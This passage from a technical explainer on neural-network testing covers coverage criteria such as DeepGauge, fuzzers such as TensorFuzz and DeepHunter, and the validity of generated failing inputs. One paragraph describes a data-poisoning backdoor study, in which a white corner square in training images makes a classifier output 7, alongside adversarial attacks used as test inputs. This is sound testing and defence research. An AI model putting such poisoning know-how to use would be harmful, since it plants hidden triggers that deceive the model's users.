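|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-multisection coverage (k = 10,000) | 39.7% | 52.3% | 22.8% | 29.6% |
| Neuron boundary coverage | 9.1% | 16.2% | 4.1% | 11.5% |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | 13.5% | 27.7% | 4.7% | 13.1% |
| Top-1 neuron coverage | 62.2% | 66.2% | 26.8% | 29.1% |
| Top-1 neuron patterns | 787 | 1,395 | 4,999 | 9,998 |

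The DeepGauge paper reports a 280% increase in ResNet-50's boundary coverage, from 4.1% to 11.5%. The increase is actually 180%, because 11.5% is 280% of 4.1%.

The ordinary test images pushed 20 of LeNet-4's 148 neurons above their training range and 7 below it. With the JSMA images, 41 neurons went above the range and the number below it stayed at 7, so the whole increase in boundary coverage came from the upper side.

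Most of the neurons that ordinary digits pushed out of range were only slightly outside it. When Ma and colleagues widened each neuron's range by half a standard deviation of its activations on either side, LeNet-4's boundary coverage on the test images fell from 9.1% to 0.7%. The BIM images pushed some of ResNet-50's neurons much further out of range. Even with the ranges widened by a full standard deviation, boundary coverage was 3.9% for the suite with BIM images, compared with 0.9% for the ordinary photographs.

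### The effect of doubling the suite

Ma and colleagues reasoned that adversarial examples reveal faults and raise coverage, so raising coverage should to some extent make a test suite better at finding faults. Their experiment does not establish this, because the suites with adversarial examples were also twice as large.

Adding inputs to a test suite cannot lower its coverage, because the original inputs still cover everything they covered before. *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (Kim, Humbatova and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a fundamental property of any coverage criterion. Adding 10,000 ordinary digits would probably have raised the suite's scores too, but the experiment does not show by how much.

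A fair comparison would have added the same number of ordinary images. This would have been easy for ImageNet, because the researchers used only 5,000 of its 50,000 test images. MNIST has only 10,000 test images, but they could have compared a suite of 10,000 ordinary digits with one of 5,000 ordinary and 5,000 adversarial digits.

Suite size matters most for k-multisection coverage with a large k. *DeepGini* (2019), a paper on choosing which tests to run first, points out that a single test usually reaches one section of each neuron's range. It cannot reach more, because the neuron has only one activation for each input. So with 10,000 sections per neuron, 5,000 photographs cannot cover more than 50% of the sections, however varied they are.

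Even below the limit, doubling the number of inputs can raise coverage substantially. If activations were spread evenly over a neuron's range, 5,000 random inputs would reach about 39% of its 10,000 sections, and 10,000 inputs would reach about 63%. The real scores were much lower (ResNet-50 went from 22.8% to 29.6%), so activations are not spread evenly. But the calculation shows that a rise of this size does not require adversarial inputs.

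The number of top-k patterns for photographs depends even more directly on the number of inputs. In both VGG-19 and ResNet-50, 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 patterns, whether k was 1, 2 or 3, possibly because the sample contained the same photograph twice. Ma and colleagues attribute the near absence of shared patterns to the size of the networks. Two photographs have different patterns if their most active neurons differ in any one layer, and VGG-19 has 25 layers and ResNet-50 has 176.

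Patterns are more informative for small networks. With k = 1, the 10,000 ordinary digits produced 76 patterns in LeNet-1. Adding 10,000 FGSM images raised the count to 77, and adding JSMA images instead raised it to 100. But this advantage disappears as k grows: with k = 3, the same 10,000 digits produced 9,684 patterns in LeNet-5.

The differences between attacks are also evidence against the idea that coverage measures the ability to find faults. Adding FGSM images to VGG-19's test suite raised boundary coverage from 2.8% to 8.7%. Adding the same number of Carlini/Wagner images raised it only to 2.9%, although Ma and colleagues describe that attack as arguably the most effective at fooling networks with minimal changes. They suggest that its smaller changes may disturb the network's internal activations less. If so, boundary coverage reflects how strongly an attack disturbs those activations,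 and an image that fools the network with only a small disturbance adds little coverage.

Ma and colleagues also conclude that faults occur in both the major function and corner-case regions, because the adversarial suites covered more of both. But they measured the coverage of whole suites and did not trace individual errors to individual neurons. Any new image can reach new sections of the major function region, whether or not the network misclassifies it, so the higher coverage does not show where the faults are.

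### Comparisons that control for size

In *An Overview of Structural Coverage Metrics for Testing Neural Networks*, Usman, Sun and colleagues (2022) kept the test suite at 1,000 images. They started with ordinary handwritten digits and replaced up to 10% of them with adversarial images generated by FGSM. K-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage all rose as the share of adversarial images grew, while neuron coverage stayed about the same at three of the four thresholds they tried. So the increases Ma and colleagues found were probably not due to suite size alone.

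The same three criteria, k-multisection, boundary and strong activation coverage, rose when Usman and colleagues replaced ordinary digits with poisoned ones, but no variant of neuron coverage did. They had trained the network on data in which 600 of the 60,000 images had a small white square in the corner, which taught it to classify any digit with the square as a 7. The result is promising for the three criteria because a backdoor of this kind does not show up on ordinary test images. But a developer who did not know about the poisoned images would include them when measuring each neuron's range, so the activations caused by the square would count as normal.

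Neither experiment shows how large the effect was, because Usman and colleagues rescaled the differences in their main results. A small rise can therefore look the same as a large one. They also did not include images that were altered just as much but still classified correctly, so it is unclear whether the criteria respond to errors or just to altered images.

In *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing*, Yuan, Pang and Wang (2021) compared 1,000 altered test images with the full set of 10,000 test images while testing a new criterion of their own. They altered the images with methods used to make adversarial examples, but not enough to change the network's answers. In their view, the altered images should have scored lower than the full set because there were fewer of them and they revealed no errors. Kim and colleagues report that only the new criterion scored them lower. Yuan and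 colleagues concluded that the older criteria respond to how unfamiliar altered images are rather than to their ability to reveal faults.

Kim and colleagues dispute the assumption that such images are poor tests, arguing that altering an image can bring it close to the point where the network changes its answer. They deliberately made 101 faulty versions of a network. A set of altered images detected 46 of them, and the ordinary test set detected 44. The difference is too small to show that the altered images were better, but the result does show that they can detect faults.

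In *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues, including DeepGauge's first author Lei Ma, made a more direct comparison on language models. They started with 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly, then added either 5,000 adversarial versions or 5,000 versions with harmless changes to characters or words. The table shows how many percentage points each addition contributed, averaged over models of the same type.

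| Type of language model | Boundary coverage: harmless | Boundary coverage: adversarial | Strong activation: harmless | Strong activation: adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoder-only (such as Llama) | 21.6 | 22.1 | 21.8 | 22.6 |
| Encoder-only (such as BERT) | 19.3 | 19.8 | 19.4 | 20.1 |
| Encoder-decoder (T5) | 20.8 | 19.9 | 20.6 | 20.9 |

The harmless changes produced nearly all of the increase. Ren and colleagues found that the adversarial texts added only about 0.3 percentage points across the criteria they studied. The difference in strong activation coverage was statistically significant for all three types of model, but it is far too small for a tester to judge from it whether a suite contains errors.

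These harmlessly altered inputs do not quite show what natural inputs would have done, but another experiment in the paper comes closer. Ren and colleagues took 2,500 unaltered texts from one class, all of which Llama 2 had classified correctly, and measured a boundary coverage of 31.3%. Adding 2,500 more from the same class raised it to 32.7%. Adding 2,500 from a different class instead raised it to 45.0%, although the model had classified all of those correctly too. Boundary coverage can therefore rise by more than 13 percentage points without the test suite revealing any errors.

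This also shows that the criteria measure how varied a test suite is. The last two suites were the same size, and the more varied one scored much higher. In a similar comparison, 5,000 different texts scored 45.0%, while 5,000 slight variations on a small number of texts scored 26.3%. Boundary and strong activation coverage ranked the suites by variety for all three models in that comparison.

These results come from language models and may not carry over exactly to image classifiers. But an earlier study, *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2020), also controlled for test suite size and found that criteria based on a network's structure do not in general indicate how well a suite finds errors.

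### How the authors' position has changed

Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues do not seem to have published a direct reply to the objection about suite size, but the DeepGauge paper had already cautioned that higher coverage does not necessarily mean that tests will reveal new defects, in neural networks or in ordinary software. Later the same year, *Secure Deep Learning Engineering* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) said it was still unclear how to design a criterion that captures how much confidence a set of tests should give.

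In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren and colleagues go further, arguing that coverage could rise after adversarial examples are added because of the errors or simply because there are more samples. They say earlier tests of sensitivity to adversarial examples overlooked this effect of suite size. They conclude that the current criteria are useful for assessing simple forms of variety but are largely a placebo for revealing adversarial errors. Lei Ma is a co-author, so this paper is the closest thing to a reply, and it largely accepts the objection.

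### Activations that never occurred in training

DeepGauge records which inputs push which neurons beyond their training range. Neither neuron coverage nor accuracy provides this information. The record needs no labels and requires little bookkeeping. For ResNet-50, boundary coverage tracks 188,118 corner-case regions, whereas k-multisection coverage with k = 10,000 tracks about 940 million sections.

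A developer could use the record to choose which images to inspect closely. Suppose a few images from a car's camera push hundreds of neurons out of range, while most push only one or two. The developer could look at those few first and might find that they all show tunnels, which the training data did not include. This would reveal a gap in the data even if the network happened to give the right answer for each image.

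A model can classify an input correctly even when an activation falls outside its range. In the three language models for which Ren and colleagues report separate figures, the 5,000 ordinary texts, all classified correctly, reached 45% to 50% of the corner-case regions. Coverage also depends on the data used to set the ranges, because adding training examples can widen a range but never narrow it. Ren and colleagues list the choice of this data as an open problem.

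The overall percentage is harder to use than the individual records because it can vary greatly between studies, so a developer cannot take a score from one paper as a target for another network. Ma and colleagues reported boundary coverage of 43.3% for LeNet-1 and 8.6% for LeNet-5 on the MNIST test set. Usman and colleagues reported 0.87% and 0.58% for networks with the same names on the same 10,000 images. The two teams probably used different trained weights, and they may have counted different layers.

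Usman and colleagues also examined how the scores for LeNet-5 grew as they added test images. Neuron coverage and top-k coverage reached their maximum after about a tenth of the test set, while the three range-based criteria kept rising. They regard this as an advantage, because a tester can still see some benefit from the remaining images. It also means two suites can be compared only if they are the same size.

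DeepGauge measures test suites, but Huang and colleagues note that it has no algorithm for generating tests to meet its criteria and relied on existing attacks for additional images. Later tools, including DeepHunter, use the criteria to guide a search that mutates inputs at random.

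## How does TensorFuzz search for rare failures?

TensorFuzz makes small random changes to an input and runs the network on the result. If the changed input puts the network into a state unlike any seen with earlier inputs, TensorFuzz keeps it as a starting point for further changes, so the search can move step by step towards behaviour that no image in the test set produces. Unlike DeepXplore, TensorFuzz needs no gradients, and it needs a second network only if the tester wants to compare two.

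### Fuzzing ordinary programs

A fuzzer runs a program on many randomly altered inputs and records the ones that make it crash. Coverage-guided fuzzers, such as the popular AFL and libFuzzer, also record which parts of the code run for each input. They keep a collection of inputs, called a corpus. They pick an input from it, alter it at random, and add the altered version to the corpus if it triggers code that no earlier input did.

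Suppose a program checks its input one character at a time and crashes only if the input is "BUG!". A random four-byte input matches about once in 4.3 billion tries. But an input that starts with "B" passes the first check and runs new code, so the fuzzer keeps it and then has to find only the "U". If each mutation replaces one of the four bytes with a random value, and the fuzzer always continues from its most advanced input, each character takes about 1,000 tries and the whole search about 4,000. Coverage would not help with Pei and colleagues' example of 0xdeadbeef, because that program compares the whole number at once and a partial match runs no new code.

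Fuzzers of this kind can also test the ordinary code that surrounds a neural network. *Finding Bugs in TensorFlow with LibFuzzer* (2017) describes running libFuzzer on parts of TensorFlow, Google's library for building neural networks, and finding bugs in the code that reads PNG and JPEG images.

Ordinary code coverage is of little use for fuzzing the network itself. *TensorFuzz* points out that many of the branches in a network's code depend on the size of the matrices, not on the numbers inside them. A fuzzer such as AFL would therefore have little basis for keeping one mutated input over another. Odena and Goodfellow kept the fuzzing loop but replaced the measure of coverage.

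### The loop

The tester supplies at least one valid input to seed the corpus. TensorFuzz then repeats five operations until the tester stops it. An input chooser picks an element of the corpus, a mutator changes it, and the network runs on the mutant. An objective function checks whether the network has reached the state the tester is looking for, and if so, TensorFuzz saves the mutant as a test case. Separately, a coverage analyser checks whether the network's activations are new, and if so, TensorFuzz adds the mutant to the corpus.

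The input chooser favours recent additions. If t_k is the time at which input c_k joined the corpus, the probability of choosing it at time t is

p(c_k, t) = e^(t_k − t) / Σ_j e^(t_j − t)

Suppose the corpus contains three inputs that were added at times 1, 3 and 4, and the chooser picks one at time 5. Their weights are e⁻⁴ ≈ 0.018, e⁻² ≈ 0.135 and e⁻¹ ≈ 0.368, which sum to about 0.521. Dividing each weight by this sum gives selection probabilities of about 3.5%, 26% and 70.5%.

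Odena and Goodfellow reasoned that mutating a recent input is more likely to produce new coverage and that this advantage fades with time. In their formula, the advantage fades only when newer inputs arrive, because the current time t appears in every term and cancels out. If nothing joined the corpus until time 100, the input from time 4 would still have a 70.5% chance of being chosen. The unit of time also matters. If the three inputs had joined at times 10, 30 and 40, the newest would have a 99.995% chance, and the search would almost never choose the others. Choosing at random with equal probabilities also worked acceptably in their applications, but they found the formula faster.

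For images, the mutator adds white noise, a separate random amount for each pixel. The tester can also limit how far any pixel may move from its value in the original seed, no matter how many mutations the mutator makes. For text, the mutator deletes, adds or replaces one random character. TensorFuzz restricts all inputs to the right format, so an image keeps its size and brightness range, and a text contains only characters that occurred in the training data.

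### When a state counts as new

TensorFuzz stores a list of activations for every input in the corpus. It treats each list as a point in space and measures the ordinary straight-line (Euclidean) distance between points. With a(x) as the list of activations for input x, C as the corpus and L as a distance that the tester chooses, a mutant x is new if

min_{x′ ∈ C} ‖a(x) − a(x′)‖ > L

The toy network described earlier has activations of (1, 0, 1) for one input and (4, 0, 0) for another. The distance between them is √(3² + 0² + 1²) ≈ 3.2. If the first input is already in the corpus, the second counts as new when L is 2 but not when L is 4. The second input would not count as new under neuron coverage with a threshold of 0, because the only neuron it activates was also active for the first input.

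Measuring distance also detects new combinations of activations. In Pei and colleagues' clown example, suppose a face gives the "nose" and "red" neurons activations of (1, 0), a red car gives (0, 1) and the clown gives (1, 1). The clown is at a distance of 1 from both the face and the car, so it counts as new for any L below 1, even though they have already covered both neurons.

Comparing each mutant with the whole corpus would become slow as the corpus grows, so TensorFuzz uses FLANN, an existing software library, to find an approximate nearest neighbour. This neighbour may be farther away than the true nearest one, so TensorFuzz will sometimes keep a mutant that is not new. The extra mutants use some memory and time, but the approximation does not make TensorFuzz discard useful ones.

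### Why not use neuron coverage or the DeepGauge criteria?

Odena and Goodfellow wanted a measure that was quick to compute, worked for any kind of network, was hard to bring to its maximum, and rewarded gradual progress. They rejected neuron coverage because it was designed for ReLU neurons and because Sun and colleagues had brought it close to 100% with 25 images. Once a measure reaches its maximum, a fuzzer can't use it to identify promising mutants.

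Odena and Goodfellow dismissed DeepGauge's neuron boundary coverage for a similar reason. They wrote that a few examples are enough to exhaust it because it treats each neuron independently. They gave no measurements, and Ma and colleagues' results contradict them. In those results, 10,000 photographs, half of them adversarial, reached only 11.5% of ResNet-50's corner-case regions. Odena and Goodfellow's objection does hold for new combinations, such as the clown's.

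Sun and colleagues had also proposed criteria modelled on MC/DC, which apply to pairs of neurons in adjacent layers. One criterion requires two inputs between which a neuron in one layer and a neuron in the next both change sign, while every other neuron in the earlier layer keeps its sign. Odena and Goodfellow considered these criteria an improvement on neuron coverage and possibly useful for formal methods. But the criteria rely on a strict sequence of layers, which many modern networks do not have, and they would need changes to work with convolutional networks, the usual kind for images.

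The difficulty with TensorFuzz's own coverage measure is choosing the distance threshold L. If L is very small, nearly every mutant counts as new, so the corpus fills with trivial variations and coverage no longer guides the search. With a very large L, no mutant counts as new and the fuzzer keeps mutating its original seeds. A value that works for one network may be useless for another whose activations are ten times larger.

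The tester also has to choose which activations to store. Odena and Goodfellow often got good results from storing only the logits, which are the network's final scores before it turns them into probabilities, or only the layer before them. A digit classifier has just ten logits, so comparing them is fast. But two images with the same logits then count as the same, even if they produced different activations in earlier layers. The paper leaves both choices to trial and error.

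Neuron coverage and most of the DeepGauge criteria give a percentage, but nearest-neighbour coverage has no known maximum. Its only score is the size of the corpus, which depends on L. A tester can use it to guide a search, but not to measure how much of the network's behaviour remains untested.

### Three experiments against random search

Odena and Goodfellow compared TensorFuzz with a random search that had no coverage guidance.

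| Failure sought | Budget for the random search | TensorFuzz | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not-a-number value in a digit classifier | 100,000 samples in each of 10 runs | Found in all 10 runs | Never found |
| Different answers from 32-bit and 16-bit versions of a digit classifier | As many mutations as TensorFuzz | Found near about 70% of the images fuzzed | None found |
| Ten blacklisted words from a language model | 24 hours, the same as TensorFuzz | 6 words | 1 word |

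"Not a number", or NaN, is what a computer returns for a calculation with no defined result, such as zero divided by zero. It spreads because almost any further arithmetic on a NaN gives another NaN. TensorFuzz trained a digit classifier with a deliberately careless version of the cross-entropy loss, which measures error using the logarithm of a probability. If rounding turns a tiny probability into exactly 0, its logarithm is minus infinity, and multiplying that by 0 gives NaN. The classifier reached 98% accuracy on held-out images, and no image in the MNIST dataset caused a NaN, so ordinary testing would not have revealed the fault.

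The result shows that TensorFuzz can find a fault that a complete dataset misses, though the researchers had planted that fault. It is less clear that the coverage measure was responsible. TensorFuzz mutates its own earlier mutants, so noise accumulates. After 100 rounds, a pixel has typically moved ten times as far as after one, ignoring the limits on brightness. The paper does not specify whether the random search could also build on its earlier mutants. If it always started from the original images, it may have failed because it never got far enough from them. A version of TensorFuzz that kept mutants at random, without checking whether they were new, would have settled the question.

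Odena and Goodfellow doubted that gradients would find NaN errors faster, because there is no obvious way to measure how close an ordinary number is to being NaN, and a gradient-based search needs a measure to increase. A search could instead target the calculation that produces the NaN, for example by pushing the number inside a logarithm towards 0. Yan and colleagues later used gradient back-propagation to expose numerical bugs, in a 2021 paper cited by *Toward Understanding Deep Learning Framework Bugs* (2022).

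One experiment tested quantisation, which stores a network's numbers with fewer bits so that the network runs faster or fits on a smaller device. Odena and Goodfellow trained a digit classifier with 32-bit numbers, then cut its weights and activations to 16 bits. The two versions gave the same answer for all 10,000 MNIST test images. TensorFuzz then searched for images that the two versions classified differently, keeping every pixel within 0.4 of its original value.

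If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a change of 0.4 is large for a digit. It can turn a black background to 0.4 and a white stroke to 0.6, leaving little contrast between them. It is also larger than the 0.25 in the FGSM attack on digits described earlier. Random noise will seldom move every pixel in the worst direction, so many of the images would still be legible, but they would look very different from ordinary handwriting.

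Odena and Goodfellow describe the disagreements as real errors that could have occurred in use. Such errors are possible but probably rare. None of the 10,000 test images produced a disagreement, so the rate for similar images is very likely below 0.03%. They do not state how many images they fuzzed. Their graph shows ten runs, some of them unsuccessful, so "70%" may mean seven images out of ten.

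The third experiment tested a small language model trained to write in the style of Shakespeare, one character at a time. The fuzzer mutated the opening text and measured coverage on the model's internal state after the model had read it. The researchers looked for two kinds of undesirable output, repeated words and words from a blacklist. Coverage-guided search and random search both found repeated words. Coverage-guided search also produced six blacklisted words, compared with one for random search, but each method was run only once.

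### Failures that need no label

Two of these failures are easier to recognise than a misclassification. If mutating an image of a digit changes the network's answer from 4 to 9, someone has to decide whether the image still shows a 4. A NaN ("not a number") is never the correct output, so the test oracle is a one-line check that can run millions of times without human review.

The oracle for a quantised network is the original network. Some of DeepXplore's disagreements are hard to interpret because two independently trained classifiers may reasonably disagree about a smudged digit. A quantised network, however, is meant to reproduce the original's answers with fewer computing resources, so any disagreement is a failure, even if the digit is illegible or the quantised network happens to be right. The disagreement alone does not show whether the failure matters. If the original network is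 almost undecided between two digits, rounding alone can change the answer, and a developer may not care.

The version of *TensorFuzz* presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2019, which added Catherine Olsson and David Andersen as authors, extends this approach by combining fuzzing with property-based testing, in which a tester specifies a property that a function should always have and software generates inputs to check it. The researchers used it to find broken loss functions in popular public code on GitHub, which answers the objection that the NaN experiment relied on a planted fault. They also used it in making TensorFlow faster. A suitable property for such work is that the faster version of a function returns the same results as the old one.

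TensorFuzz did not become a standard part of software development. Its developers call it a prototype in the notes that accompany the code, and say they hoped people would use it on real software. *Tensor-Based Batch Fuzzing with Adaptive Perturbation Scaling for Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Sui, 2026) reports that nobody has maintained the code since 2019.

### DeepHunter: mutations that should preserve the label

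*DeepHunter* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2019) uses fuzzing to find misclassifications. It replaces TensorFuzz's white noise with image changes that should not alter the correct answer, so the seed's label can serve as the oracle. It also uses neuron coverage and DeepGauge's criteria instead of nearest-neighbour distances.

DeepHunter changes images in eight ways. Four alter pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur and noise) and four alter the geometry (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotation). It can apply the pixel changes repeatedly but allows only one geometric change between a seed and any of its descendants, because several in a row tend to produce unrecognisable images. *Coverage-Guided Fuzzing for Deep Neural Networks* (2018), an earlier paper on the tool, also limits how many pixels may change and by how much. Xie and colleagues reported that 98% of the mutants were valid in the best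 case.

DeepHunter starts by mutating images that the network classifies correctly. If the network gives a mutant a different class from the original, DeepHunter saves the mutant as an error and does not mutate it further. If the class stays the same, DeepHunter adds the mutant to the corpus only if it increases coverage.

TensorFuzz favours recent inputs, but DeepHunter's main strategy favours inputs that it has not used much. Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner (2026), in *FuzzInsight*, give the rule as follows, where g(s) is the number of times the fuzzer has already mutated input s:

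P(s) = 1 − g(s)/γ if g(s) < (1 − p_min) · γ, and p_min otherwise

With γ = 10 and p_min = 0.2, for example, an unused input has a value of 1. The value falls to 0.6 after four mutations and stays at 0.2 from the eighth onwards, so the fuzzer never abandons an input.

*Coverage-guided Fuzzing for Feedforward Neural Networks*, a short paper on the tool by Xie, Chen and colleagues, compared several settings on LeNet-4, a small digit classifier. Each run started from 500 correctly classified images and lasted 2,000 iterations of about a quarter of a second each.

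| How the fuzzer chose inputs | Coverage that guided it | Errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Least used first | Neuron coverage | 2,096 |
| Least used first | Top-k neuron coverage | 2,032 |
| Least used first | Strong neuron activation coverage | 1,858 |
| Least used first | Neuron boundary coverage | 1,743 |
| Least used first | k-multisection coverage | 1,124 |
| All equally likely | Neuron coverage | 2,030 |
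| TensorFuzz's rule | Neuron coverage | 680 |
| DeepTest's rule | Neuron coverage | 677 |
| Random testing | None | 390 |

Every guided run found more errors than random testing. The runs with TensorFuzz's and DeepTest's rules found about 1.7 times as many, and the others about three to five times as many. Among the coverage criteria, neuron coverage, the simplest, found the most errors, although Ma and colleagues had criticised it as too coarse to distinguish good test suites from bad ones. K-multisection coverage, which records each neuron in the finest detail, found the fewest.

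Most of the benefit over TensorFuzz's rule came from spreading the effort across inputs, since choosing them with equal probability found only 3% fewer errors than using the formula for P(s). The longer DeepHunter study likewise concluded that diversity matters more than recency in choosing seeds. Xie and colleagues explain that ordinary fuzzers favour recent inputs because, when an input has just reached a new branch of a program, its mutants are likely to reach neighbouring branches. A network has no such branches to explore, and a fuzzer that keeps returning to its latest mutants spends most of its time on variations of a few images.

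Xie and colleagues found the 680 errors by combining TensorFuzz's rule for choosing inputs with DeepHunter's mutations and neuron coverage. They used no other part of TensorFuzz, so the comparison does not test its nearest-neighbour coverage.

The error counts also include many near-duplicates. The best run averaged about four errors for each of the 500 starting images, and it found more errors than it had iterations, so some iterations must have produced several. As with DeepXplore's disagreements, the count does not measure how many different faults the network has.

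DeepHunter can also compare a network with its quantised version, as TensorFuzz does. Xie and colleagues found the criteria based on corner-case regions useful for this task, so the best coverage criterion may depend on the kind of failure the tester is looking for.

### How much of the test data does a fuzzer use?

Vekariya and colleagues studied the choice of inputs on a larger scale. They tested 84 configurations, combining three selection rules, seven coverage criteria and four image datasets, and ran each for 15,000 iterations. The mutations included fog, rain and motion blur. They used all correctly classified test images as seeds, whereas earlier studies had used a random sample. They measured the share of seeds that led to at least one misclassified mutant.

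The share was 7.0% with TensorFuzz's rule, 64.6% with DeepHunter's and 77.6% with a new rule called Equalized Sampling. By default, Equalized Sampling skips a seed once the fuzzer has mutated it and its descendants about 100 times.

TensorFuzz's low figure is largely a result of how it chooses inputs. Vekariya and colleagues describe a version that, instead of using the exponential formula, takes the five newest inputs and one random input from the whole corpus, then picks one of the six. Only one pick in six can therefore reach older inputs. Over 15,000 iterations, that gives about 2,500 random picks for test sets of 10,000 to 26,032 images. This matters a lot if different images reveal different weaknesses, but hardly at all if the tester is looking for one NaN and any seed will do.

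The coverage criteria differed most in running time. K-multisection coverage averaged 52 hours per run and neuron coverage about 18.6 hours, while three newer criteria took between 128 and 152 minutes. The newer criteria use the activations of a single layer as one list and measure how unusual that list is compared with the training data. TensorFuzz also uses a layer's activations as one list, so the timings support that part of its design, although Vekariya and colleagues did not test its nearest-neighbour coverage.

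All seven criteria led to similar results. Retraining the networks on the misclassified mutants raised accuracy on other fuzzed images by an average of 77.5 percentage points, with only modest differences between criteria. The slower criteria therefore brought little benefit for the extra time. All 84 configurations used coverage guidance, so the study does not show whether the faster criteria were worth using either.

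The gain of 77.5 points is less impressive than it looks, partly because the fuzzed images were ones that a network had already misclassified, so accuracy on them started out very low by design. The retrained networks had also learned from images with the same kinds of fog, rain and blur. Accuracy on the original test set fell by an average of only 0.4 points, but the retraining images were altered copies of images from that set, so the set is a less independent check than usual.

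### Fuzzing in batches

Graphics processors can run a network on many inputs at once in little more time than one input takes. TensorFuzz sent its mutants to the network in batches, but it created them and checked their coverage with slower, general-purpose code. Zhang and Sui moved the entire loop onto the graphics processor. Their fuzzer works on a set of problems at once. Each problem consists of an image, a permitted range for every pixel, and the requirement that the network's answer stay correct. Many of the problems come from the verification competition described earlier.

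The table compares their fastest version with a baseline that handles one input at a time. A violation is a mutant within the permitted range that the network misclassifies.

| Images | Violations, one at a time → batch | Inputs per second, one at a time → batch | Neuron coverage, one at a time → batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | 19,229 → 75,208 | 79.6 → 417.9 | 100% → 100% |
| CIFAR-100 | 14,562 → 61,527 | 15.2 → 524.0 | 57.2% → 64.1% |
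| TinyImageNet | 16,890 → 25,274 | 10.9 → 430.7 | 59.0% → 70.0% |

The batch fuzzer processed 5 to 40 times as many inputs per second as the baseline and found 1.5 to 4 times as many violations. It did this in less time, with 60 seconds for each network, while the baseline had 60 seconds for each problem. Zhang and Sui wrote the baseline themselves to imitate DeepHunter because they found no official open-source version, although Xie and colleagues had published a link to their code in 2019.

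Zhang and Sui attribute the batch fuzzer's gain mainly to speed, but judging by their figures, its mutants were also far more likely to fail. For traffic signs, it tested 417.9 inputs per second on three networks for 60 seconds each. That comes to about 75,200 inputs, almost exactly the number of violations it found. The baseline ran for longer and must have tried around 200,000 inputs, of which fewer than one in ten was a violation. One difference is that the batch fuzzer scaled the size of its changes to each problem's permitted range, while the baseline used the same small step throughout.

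The fuzzer's scoring also inflates its violation counts. A mutant that increases neuron coverage gets 10 points, a violation gets 100, and the fuzzer chooses its next inputs in proportion to their points. It therefore keeps returning to images that already fail, and small changes to a failing image usually produce another failure. The traffic-sign runs found more than 1,600 violations per problem on average. The number of problems with at least one violation would be more useful to a developer.

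This tool relies less on random mutation and coverage than TensorFuzz does. Half of its mutation rounds follow the gradient, using FGSM or PGD, so it is partly an adversarial attack. On the traffic-sign networks, both methods reached 100% neuron coverage, although one found four times as many violations as the other. Once every neuron counts as covered, only violations can guide the search.

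## When is a failing test input a real fault?

DeepXplore, DeepHunter and similar tools alter an input and report a failure if the network's answer changes. The report is correct only if the altered input could occur in use and the expected answer still applies to it. An altered image may no longer show anything the network should recognise, or may be too ambiguous for people to agree on an answer. It may also show something different from the original, so that the network's new answer is right. Even if the network is clearly wrong, hundreds of failing images may come from a single weakness.

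### A 5 that turns into a 6

A handwritten 5 becomes a 6 if its lower curve closes into a loop. Suppose a tool narrows the gap a little at each step and keeps 5 as the expected answer. After five steps, everyone still reads a 5, so if the network outputs 6, that is a real fault. After fifteen steps, half the readers see a 5 and half see a 6, so neither answer is clearly wrong, although 2 would be. After twenty-five steps, everyone reads a 6 and the network outputs 6, but the tool reports a failure because the expected answer is still 5. If the tool then adds noise until nobody can see a digit, no digit is the right answer.

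*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) reports a similar case from an experiment. A generator started from a house number showing a 5 and produced an image that people read as a 1.

A valid input belongs to the task's domain and still has the label assumed for it. Riccio and Tonella measured these conditions separately, asking first whether a person could confidently give the image a label from the domain, which makes it recognisable, and then whether that label was the original one. A recognisable image need not be realistic, so their test does not show that a camera could take such a picture. They mention a digitally altered dog that looks very odd but is still clearly an animal.

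### What people saw in 1,080 failing images

Riccio and Tonella compared five test input generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels directly. Riccio and Tonella adapted DeepXplore to look for errors in one network instead of disagreements between several. Sinvad and Feature Perturbations alter the numbers inside a generative model, a network that has learned to produce new images resembling its training data. DeepJanus converts an image of a digit into a line drawing, bends the lines and converts it back.

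Each generator produced 100 handwritten digits and 100 house numbers that a network misclassified. All except DeepJanus also produced 20 misclassified photographs. Every digit and house number was meant to show a 5, and every photograph was meant to show a pizza.

The researchers recruited 220 assessors through the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk. Two assessors judged each image, and each either chose a class or answered that the image did not belong to the domain. The researchers left out any image if the two disagreed about whether it belonged. The table gives the share of the remaining images that the assessors recognised, and the share of the recognised images that had kept their label.

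| Generator | Digits: recognisable | Digits: label kept | House numbers: recognisable | House numbers: label kept | Photographs: recognisable | Photographs: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
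| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | not tested | not tested |

Overall, people recognised about 90% of the images, so changed labels were the bigger problem. Only 38% of the recognisable house numbers still showed a 5. All 100 of Sinvad's house numbers would count as failures without this check. The assessors agreed on 74 of them and recognised 67, but only about six of those 67 had kept their label.

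DLFuzz did best on handwritten digits because it makes very small changes. But its images stay close to the originals, so it leaves most other possible inputs untested. Riccio and Tonella also consider such pixel changes more relevant to security than to ordinary use, because a working camera would rarely produce them.

The assessors disagreed about 134 of the 500 house numbers and 22 of the 500 handwritten digits. Some of the ambiguity in the house numbers probably comes from the house-number dataset, whose images are small and often blurred. The assessors did not rate unaltered house numbers, so the study does not show how much of it the generators added. The study also used only one starting class per task, and a 5 may be easier or harder to turn into another digit than a 0.

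### Why failures are less often valid than other test inputs

Most of the failures a testing tool reports can be spurious even when nearly all the images it generates keep their label. Suppose it generates 1,000 images and 980 keep their label, which matches the best validity rate reported for DeepHunter. A network that is 99% accurate on those 980 misclassifies about 10. If it correctly classifies the other 20 by what they now show, the tool reports those as failures too, because it still expects their original labels. About two-thirds of the reported failures are then spurious.

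The share of failing inputs that are invalid rises as the network improves, because the network makes fewer real mistakes but just as many inputs have changed labels. Riccio and Tonella cite an earlier experiment of theirs that found this pattern.

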